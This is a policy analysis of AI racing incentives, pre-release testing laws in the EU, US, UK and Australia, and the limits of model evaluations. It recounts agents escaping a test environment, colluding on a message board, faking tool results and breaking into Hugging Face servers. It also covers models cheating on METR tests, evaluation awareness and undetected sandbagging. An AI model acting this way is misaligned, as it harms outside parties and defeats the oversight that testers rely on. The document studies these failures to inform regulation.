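A model that follows its user's wishes more faithfully is more dangerous if the user intends to rob a bank's customers. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but the phishing example shows why refusals can't stop all misuse. In its plans for Astra, OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as separate dangers, each needing its own safeguards.

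The owner of a model has even more power than a user, because an owner can remove the safeguards or retrain the model. AISI looked at downloadable biological models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. The method worked well, but fine-tuning (further training on new data) could undo it. On cyber tasks, AISI found that two recent downloadable models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A frontier developer's safeguards may therefore keep a given level of hacking skill away from reckless owners for less than a year.

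### How faster development offsets safer technology

Better alignment methods can also change how fast developers choose to go. Gan tests this by varying the safety yield, the amount of safety knowledge that a month of research produces. In his main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 percent, and it would cut it by about 73 percent if the yield were 25 percent higher. If developers didn't change their speed, the higher yield would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent.

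But the developers do change their speed. Once safety research is more productive, less danger remains for an extra month to remove, so a month's delay at the old speed no longer cuts the hazard by the 8.3 percent that a racing developer requires. Developers raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. The faster pace cancels about a quarter of the safety gain, and up to about a third for larger improvements.

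Simply doing more safety research has a similar effect. Gan finds that if all developers had to put 25 percent of their computing power into safety research instead of 5 percent, they would put the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. The risk would still be 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed.

That result exposes a weakness in the model. Gan leaves out the money developers earn from customers along the way, so they lose nothing when they take computing power away from those customers. A real company would lose revenue, so it would probably speed up less. The result also doesn't show that safety gains generally lead developers to speed up. In the main scenario, the value of a month's delay to racing developers is near its peak, so a large change in the productivity of safety research, in either direction, can lower it. Developers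 also speed up, and much more sharply, when Gan makes safety research a quarter less productive.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes restraint easier, because a firm that keeps pace with the safety threshold gives up less by not racing. In the earlier example, where the threshold moved at half the top speed, both firms preferred to race below a hazard of 0.5, and permanent racing stopped being an equilibrium above 1.0. If the threshold moves at nine tenths of the top speed, and the hazard doesn't depend on how far past the threshold a firm goes, those limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. At a hazard of 0.3, two firms would have raced under the slower threshold, but permanent racing is not an equilibrium under the faster one.

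The improvement is smaller if the hazard starts at zero and grows as firms get further ahead of the threshold. When the threshold can move almost as fast as the firms, racing firms stay only slightly ahead of it for a long time. This makes racing less dangerous as well as less profitable relative to pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard grows slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when the speed of safety progress is arbitrarily close to the firms' top speed.

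In both models, successful alignment research can speed up AI development. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this can be harmless, since firms that keep pace with a faster-moving threshold advance faster without any risk of disaster. In Gan's, developers are safer than before but still race. A government that funds alignment research should therefore not expect it to slow the race, and may get less safety than the laboratory results suggest.

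### How far better alignment can go

Still, companies have commercial reasons to build well-behaved models. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, that customer has a good reason to try another company's agent. If customers reward reliability, competition pushes developers towards alignment, and the race models are too pessimistic because they count safety only as a cost. The fall in serious flags from Sol to Astra is consistent with this, although we can't tell whether customers, engineers or fear of regulators caused it.

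This argument works best for failures that are common and hurt the customer. In the simulation that Socket describes, reviewers flagged Astra about once in 1,600 tasks and Sol about once in 740. Somebody who tried each model on a hundred tasks would probably see no serious failure from either, and would have no reason to pay more for the better one. Large customers could run better tests, but they still have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, such as the open-source maintainer in AISI's incident, who wasn't anyone's customer. Customers who are criminals prefer a model that does what they ask.

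A second hope is that AI will do much of the alignment research itself. Gan's main scenario may be too pessimistic about this, because it assumes that as the models improve, capability research becomes ten times as productive while the safety yield stays the same. If AI helped both kinds of research equally, the later and most dangerous months would look better than they do in his figures. But doubling the safety yield from the start doesn't solve the problem. Gan finds that racing developers then use all the computing power they don't need for safety, and run a 44 percent risk, compared with 3.5 percent under a common rule.

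The best argument for putting alignment first is that rules can't replace it. AISI's July test ended without serious harm partly because a maintainer was suspicious and a member of the public opened a strange file in an isolated environment. AISI says that the margin was narrow in several cases and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. AISI's agents also never tried to break out of their secure environment. An institution that relies on technical barriers and inspectors needs the AI system to be reasonably cooperative, or at least not much better at getting past safeguards than people are at building them.

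Rules that slow development are valuable because they give researchers time to make models safer. When Gan sets the safety yield to zero, so that waiting produces no safety gains, an extra month of delay only adds exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow developers down. If the research succeeds, someone must still decide who should have access to a model, what it may connect to, and how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. Without a public rule, the developer makes most of those decisions.

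## Evaluation requirements before release

Some testing laws take the decision to release a model away from the developer, while others require a test but still let the developer decide. A test changes a developer's incentives only if the developer faces consequences for a bad result, so the effect of a testing law depends a lot on which kind it is.

### When skipping safety work pays

Suppose a government makes every developer wait a month between finishing a model and releasing it. A developer that would have released in March now releases in April, and its rival releases in May instead of April, so the leader is still a month ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the size of the lead limits how careful the leader can be, so the wait doesn't let the leader be more careful. A developer can still gain a month on its rivals by skipping a month of safety work, and the wait does nothing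 to reward developers that do the work. It may be useful in other ways, such as giving software companies time to fix flaws that the new model can find.

Now suppose that the government sends unsafe models back. A developer can save m months by skipping safety work. But testers catch it with probability p, and it then loses R months to repairs and a second test. Its average loss is p × R months, so skipping the work pays only if

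m > p × R.

In an illustration with invented numbers, skipping the work saves a developer 2 months, and failing the test delays it by 4 months. If testers catch 60 percent of the models whose developers skipped the work, the average delay is 2.4 months, so the developer does better by doing the work. If testers catch only 40 percent, the average delay is 1.6 months, and skipping the work puts the developer 0.4 months ahead. If they catch half, the average delay equals the time saved.

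The delay for failing has to be longer than the time the developer saved by skipping work. If a developer that fails only has to do its 2 months of work late, the delay R equals the time saved m, and skipping saves time on average whenever the developer has any chance of passing. The test also has to pass careful developers. If a developer that skipped the work fails with probability p and one that did all of it still fails with probability q, skipping saves time on average when m is greater than (p − q) × R. A test that catches 60 percent of careless developers but also fails 20 percent of careful ones therefore deters skipping no better than a test that catches 40 percent and never fails a careful developer.

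The formula treats every month as equally valuable, which is wrong for a developer that only wants to finish first. Suppose such a developer is one month behind a careful rival. It will certainly finish second if it does the safety work, but skipping the work gives it a 40 percent chance of finishing a month ahead, even under the better test. A developer that is behind may therefore skip the work and risk failing the test unless failure also brings a fine or a much longer delay.

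### What a testing law has to settle

Legislators first have to decide which models need testing. Training compute is easy to measure in advance, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Capability is a better guide, but measuring it already requires testing the model.

The choice of tester affects p. A developer's own staff know the model best, but their employer wants it to pass. Government testers don't have that conflict, though they may lack staff or computing power. The tester's level of access also affects p. A tester who sees only the finished product learns how it behaves with its filters on, while one who can switch the filters off also learns what a thief or a determined attacker could get out of it.

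The law also has to define what counts as failing an evaluation, because a developer that sets its own pass mark, as OpenAI did for Astra, will rarely have to send its model back for more work.

The next choice is who can block a release. Under an approval rule, the developer may not release the model until an authority approves it, so a slow authority keeps the model off the market. Under a weaker rule, the developer may release the model unless the authority intervenes, so a slow authority doesn't delay the release. If nobody can block the release, R is zero as far as the law is concerned, and only embarrassment or lost customers can deter the developer.

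Finally, a rule may cover only public release and not internal deployment. A developer that fails the test then loses sales but can still use the model to build the next one, which is a mild penalty for a company racing towards AI that does AI research. In a September letter on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), advocacy groups asked Senate leaders to require more examination of models before both internal and external deployment, and for the government, rather than the companies, to set the safety standards.

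### Europe's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols and document the results. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 55 sets no deadline for the evaluation, but recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for it in particular before the model first goes on the market.

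A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the details, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. A signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises to go ahead only if the model meets them. It must bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process or no qualified evaluator is available. It must also send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version first. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

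Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, either itself or through appointed experts, and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores one of these demands, although the Act's term for them is "requests".

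The European system therefore requires developers to test their models and lets regulators intervene, but it doesn't require approval before release. For a developer tempted to skip safety work, R could be large, because it would lose many customers if its model were withdrawn from the EU. But p is probably low before release, because the developer judges its own results and the Commission may not receive the full report until after launch. Even after a withdrawal, the developer could still sell the model in the United States.

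It is less clear whether the Act covers internal deployment. Recital 97 generally exempts purely internal uses, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Code calls for signatories to assess risks during development, so a developer that has signed it has a weaker argument that internal deployment is exempt.

### What is voluntary in the US order

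Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a framework for working with developers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian regulator.

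The agencies have to do this work, but developers' participation under the testing section is voluntary. A developer may ask the government whether its model counts as covered. It may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", and it may help to choose those partners. That release may come before the public one. The order sets no minimum period of access and no pass mark. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

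Some commentators think developers will have little choice in practice. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, the blogger Zvi calls the order a licensing requirement in all but name and cites Jessica Tillipman's argument that a company will have to take part to do business with the federal government. That is plausible for a developer with large government contracts. But this pressure depends on who is in office and how much they care, and a developer can't know in advance what result would get it into trouble.

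An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Zvi quotes, disliked even the shorter version because researchers without security clearances might not know whether the rules covered their own model. Developers can ask whether their model is covered, so the problem is smaller than he suggests, but another critic, Neil Chilson, points out that the order sets no firm deadline for the government to answer. Ball also asked what intelligence agencies would do in 30 days to make a model safer.

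The best answer to Ball is that the order may make everyone else safer. Trusted partners with early access can use the model to find and repair flaws in hospital or bank software before attackers get the model. This works even though the order hardly changes developers' incentives. If all developers take part, they all wait about the same time, and the careful ones gain nothing. If only some take part, they may fall up to a month behind the others, unless they can run the government's tests alongside their own.

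Outsiders can't easily check how the testing system works. In early August, an official told CBS News that the framework for testing AI models was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). More than a month later, the White House still hadn't published it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

### Government testers in Washington and London

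The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, was testing models before the order. In spring 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Meta was not among the five companies. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies can join the tests. CAISI also studies models after release.

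By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* reports that officials did not say which models they had tested or what the new agreements changed, although OpenAI confirmed that it had handed over GPT-5.5 before its public launch. The number of evaluations shows that developers are willing to cooperate, but without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether a test ever made a developer delay or change a model.

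AISI, the British institute, also relies on developers' consent. No British law requires developers to give it their models or lets it block a release. It still gets considerable access. In July, for example, it ran hacking tests with the developers' cyber filters switched off. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of a Claude model and OpenAI's o1, which shows that developers can accept publication.

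When access is voluntary, a developer has less reason to hide a worrying result because it doesn't fear a ban, and its engineers can help testers draw out the model's full capabilities. But the developer can withdraw its cooperation, and it is most likely to want to when a rival is about to launch and the tests are going badly.

### Bills in Congress and Australia's plan

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give the US government the power to stop a model. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this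 Summer*, 2026). They would have to report on a new model before or when they deploy it, but they wouldn't need permission to deploy it.

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model only if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that this power would cover development and internal use as well as deployment. A developer could demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

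According to PolicyRisk's summary, provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, and final orders would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. The developer in the earlier illustration saved 2 months by skipping safety work, so a 45-day order would delay it by less time than it saved. A single 90-day order would deter it only if the chance of getting one were above two thirds. Renewals and fines would add to the penalty. But the secretary would have to find that a catastrophe was imminent, and a developer that has only skipped some tests will rarely have caused one. The power looks more useful for stopping a plainly dangerous model than for making developers careful.

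The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December on a combined package. By 1 December, however, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add audits for recursive self-improvement and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. If this Congress doesn't pass the bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

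Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a plan with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that it would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. The government could also try to block a release, with federal courts involved. The negotiators hadn't settled how strong that power would be, and Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable". The plan might raise both p and R if auditors could arrive before release and courts acted quickly, but those parts remained open.

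*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. In late November, Cruz was still talking about finding common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. It would require large developers to test their models, but the government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model poses a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has done that much harm. The draft requires only foreseeable risk, so a judge could act before anyone was hurt. The threshold is still high, and it would protect developers, including Anthropic.

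Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks, according to Crowell & Moring. The Democrats take over both chambers in January, but there was no clear consensus in early December on which ideas a final law would include, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. The Democrats' 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster and the 67 needed to override a veto.

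Australia's government faces fewer obstacles but has put less in writing. After an OpenAI agent got into a government health-data portal in June, the government announced on 10 November that frontier AI companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models to operate in the country. They would also have to maintain security controls during both development and deployment, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, as ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports, and a new regulator could penalise companies that refuse.

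Australia's announcement did not include thresholds or a start date. Ministers described penalties for refusing an evaluation, but not what would happen to a model that did badly in one. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reported that the government was still writing the legislation. In July, White & Case had written in its *Australian AI Update* that the legislation was expected early in 2027.

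| Regime | Trigger | Tester | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | General-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market | Developer, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the Code; the Commission may also test | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| US Executive Order 14409, voluntary for developers | NSA director designates the model for its cyber capabilities, and the developer takes part | Federal agencies | None |
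| CAISI agreements, voluntary | Developer agrees | CAISI and other federal experts | None |
| UK AISI access, voluntary | Developer agrees | AISI | None |
| FRONTIER Act, bill in the House | Frontier model | Independent organisations review the developer | Commerce secretary in an emergency, subject to court review |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks, still under negotiation | Not settled | Developer shows its precautions; government auditors may test | Under discussion, with a role for federal courts |
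| Australian proposal, no draft law | "Frontier AI", not yet defined | AI Safety Institute | Not announced |

None of these is an approval regime. The EU requires a test, and Australia would require developers to allow one. The American and British arrangements now in operation require neither. China comes closer to an approval regime, because since 2023 many public chatbots there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch, though the assessment mostly covers forbidden content.

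### The comparison with drug approval

US officials have compared the testing of AI models with the approval of new drugs. A company may not sell a new drug in the US until it has given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the drug is safe and effective, and the FDA has approved it. If the evidence is weak, the drug stays off the market, and the FDA doesn't have to prove that it would cause an imminent catastrophe. This requirement creates the strongest incentive to test that a rule can create, because a company that skips the tests has no evidence to submit and so can't sell the drug.

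The systems in the table have little in common with drug approval, and the June order even rules out its defining feature. The comparison is therefore wrong as a description of current American policy, but it could still be a good proposal.

AI models are harder to compare with drugs because developers keep changing them and customers connect them to new tools, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. An approval based on one set of conditions may therefore not hold for another. The difference is one of degree, since doctors do prescribe drugs for purposes the FDA never assessed. Drug trials also aren't designed to test how criminals could misuse the product. One argument for being stricter with AI than with drugs is that an AI model can harm people who never used it, whereas a patient usually accepts a drug's risks in return for its benefits.

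The FDA's review process would also be too slow for the AI industry. The agency aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the application. A review that long would outlast the months when a typical AI model sells best, and a foreign competitor could match the model before the review ended.

Delay also harms users, and drug regulation provides some evidence of how much. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for faster reviews. The economists Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs had saved as many as 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had led to the loss of at most about 56,000. Regulators also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public blames them more readily for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. But an FDA reviewer's caution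 kept thalidomide off the American market around 1960, while it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

These numbers don't apply to AI. A patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment, but somebody waiting for a new model can keep using the old one and loses only the improvement. A month's delay matters little for most office work. It could matter a lot to a hospital that needs the new model to find security flaws before attackers do, although giving trusted partners early access can avoid most of that harm. The worst possible harm is also different. A bad drug hurts the people who take it until the regulator withdraws it, while nobody can recall a model once its developer has put it online for download.

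The FDA's rule for starting human trials would suit AI better than its final approval process. Before a company first tests a new drug on people, it sends the FDA its plans and waits 30 days. It may then begin unless the FDA orders a clinical hold. A similar rule for AI could apply before a developer's staff start using a new model widely, when most of the rules in the table don't yet apply. The wait would be short, and a slow regulator couldn't block a safe model by doing nothing. The June order includes a 30-day period, but only as a voluntary maximum, and it gives nobody the power to order a hold.

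## What a pre-release test can and cannot show

A regulator that can hold back a model still needs a test to determine whether to do so. In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tools, time and computing power and set it tasks, such as breaking into a practice network. The result shows what the model managed to do under those conditions. In a propensity evaluation, testers put the model in a sample of situations and count how often it misbehaves, for example by exceeding its permissions.

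Passing a capability test, for example by writing a working exploit, is nearly conclusive evidence that a model has the capability. Failing is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because the instructions may have been poor, the time may have been too short, or the model may have held back. Finding no misbehaviour in a propensity test is also weak evidence that a model will behave well, because rare misbehaviour may not show up in a small sample.

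### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous before anyone tests it, and the test wrongly flags 5 percent of safe models. Out of 10,000 such models, 500 are dangerous and 9,500 are safe. A test that catches 90 percent of the dangerous models lets 50 of them through, along with 9,025 safe ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50 in 9,075 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.6 percent. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, 250 get through, and the chance rises to about 2.7 percent.

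In general, if d is the chance of danger before the test, c the share of dangerous models that the test catches and f its false-alarm rate, the chance of danger after a pass is

d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)(1 − f)].

Passing the better test cuts the estimated chance of danger from 5 percent to about a ninth of that, while passing the worse one cuts it by less than half. Failing either test is still alarming, because it raises the chance to 49 percent with the better test and 34 percent with the worse one.

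Nobody knows c for a real test of a frontier model, because measuring it would take a collection of models already known to be dangerous. More tests help only if they miss different dangerous models. After a pass on the worse test, a pass on a second, independent test of the same quality would lower the risk from 2.7 to 1.4 percent. But if dangerous models pass because they recognise tests, a similar second test will miss the same ones and leave the risk about the same.

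### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 746 transcripts from tests and real conversations and asking each model which kind it was looking at. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three company families. Because the researchers asked directly, they treat the scores as an upper limit on how well a model would detect tests unprompted.

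*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert rule-breaking, and the rate in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But models broke fewer rules when they believed they were in an alignment test, so the researchers couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from recognising the tests.

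Later evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Testers can make their simulations more realistic, and models sometimes do no better than chance at telling simulated coding sessions from real ones.

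Forkast reports that Apollo found Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at high reasoning effort, compared with 16 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43 percent for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. These figures cover only what a model writes, so a fall may mean that the model recognises fewer tests or only that it mentions them less often.

This complicates one of OpenAI's best results. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, Sol did so 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Astra's score of zero could mean that it is much better behaved or that it is better at spotting this sort of test.

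A model could also deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, the company's monitors failed to detect it. OpenAI wrote, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that if Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The result shows that Astra can underperform without detection, but not that it does so without being told to.

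### Cheating, short tests and later changes

Before the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to estimate the model's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of the software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

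| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. That judgement may well be sound, but if a law had set a threshold of, say, 50 hours, Sol would have passed or failed depending on the scoring convention.

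Short tests can also miss dangerous capabilities and misconduct. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join in the misconduct the longer it let them reason, so a test with shorter runs would have made the same model look safer.

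Even a thorough test describes a model only as it was when tested. Bengio and colleagues note that a growing share of improvement comes from techniques applied after initial training, such as giving a model more computing power while it works. Users can add tools, and anyone who has a downloadable model can fine-tune it. Developers also build new products on existing models. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to its system card for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Testing a chatbot that answers one request at a time would reveal little about an agent that runs continuously.

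### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the break-in, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must attack a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret code, or "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran it with the usual cyber filters off. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but agents could download software packages from an internal server they all shared.

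The trouble had started in training on 12 May, when, according to OpenAI, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the shared server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team saw some of this activity.

In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the server. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the evaluation, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. The server crashed on 4 July. OpenAI discovered the takeover the next day, rebuilt the server and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The managers responsible for incident response hadn't understood how important the message board was.

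Agents set up a new board on 8 July. Over the next five days, about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model has ever solved.

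The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. But METR found that they believed an automated scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have just submitted the flags, but hundreds of agents worked together to fool the check they expected. Some ruined their own chances in experiments that helped the others. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR studied contained faked tool results.

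On 10 July, agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Over the next three days, they used the credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

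OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. METR's explanation fits the messages better, although its investigators spent only six days on site and relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. The difference matters because hiding the answers more securely wouldn't stop agents that are trying to learn how the scorer works.

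Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI didn't find that its agents were probably the attackers until 20 July, while investigating a separate alert about its own systems.

### Harm before release

Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so even a law requiring government approval for every release would not have applied to it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and Forkast dates its public launch to 9 July, when the message board was a day old. Two weeks earlier, METR had reported that Sol cheated in pre-release testing, but nobody had tested what hundreds of such agents would do together.

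In Anthropic's and AISI's test incidents, too, the danger to outsiders came from the testing itself, which a rule about release doesn't cover. Requiring more tests could increase this risk unless the law also covers how testers run them.

### What other checks would have caught

Testing during training might have caught the Hugging Face problem earliest. OpenAI later reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. An evaluation with impossible tasks, required before any internal use, would have had a good chance of exposing this behaviour.

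Detection alone would not have been enough, since staff received an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company says its new monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI tested it knowing what to look for. The method may also work less well on newer models, because Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and can sometimes evade the monitors when told to.

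If developers train away whatever their monitors find, the model may learn to avoid detection rather than to behave well. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer problems.

A properly contained test environment would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents tried to do. OpenAI thought it had one, but the shared server provided a way out. Anthropic needed something simpler, a check that the test was really offline. To contain its tests, AISI would have had to give up the internet access it had chosen to allow, and would have learned less about what the models could do. Containment prevents damage during a test, but it doesn't make the result more accurate, and an obviously artificial environment may be easier for a model to recognise as a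 test.

Testing again after release would not have helped Hugging Face, but it lets testers look for dangers that nobody had thought of before. OpenAI got the 48 percent figure for Sol from a test it designed after Sol was on sale. Repeat tests could also cover new products such as dots.

Safety cases shift the burden of proof to the company responsible for the hazard. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator must set out the hazards and argue, with evidence, that it has controlled them. For AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to try. They added a fourth option for the future, which is to rely on the judgement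 of AI advisers that have proved credible.

Under this approach, an inconclusive test counts against release. METR's three estimates for Sol would not support an argument from inability unless the developer could explain why the highest one was wrong. Li and colleagues think that a safety case based on a test the model can easily recognise has to account for the possibility that the model behaves differently in use. Once a model is as capable as Astra, the developer can no longer use inability as an argument against cyber risk, so the safety case has to rest on controls and trust, where the evidence is weaker.

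A safety case for restarting ExploitGym on 7 July would have had to explain why agents that had just taken over one server couldn't escape through its replacement. Having to explain that might have prevented the break-in. But the managers who would have approved the case didn't understand the message board, and the document could have been written confidently without mentioning it. A safety case needs a sceptical reader who can check it against the company's own records. METR similarly says that ordinary pre-release testing can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring unless testers have deep access to the developer's internal systems.

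## Independent audits of developers

An auditor can give a safety case the sceptical reading it needs. Auditors check whether a company does what it claims to do, which requires access to its logs, records and staff, whereas testers examine what one model does under certain conditions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives outside auditors two jobs. They rigorously check what a developer claims about safety and security, and they assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on deep access to non-public information. Many of its authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would gain from demand for audits, but the paper openly discusses how much an audit can miss.

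### Why testing a model is not enough

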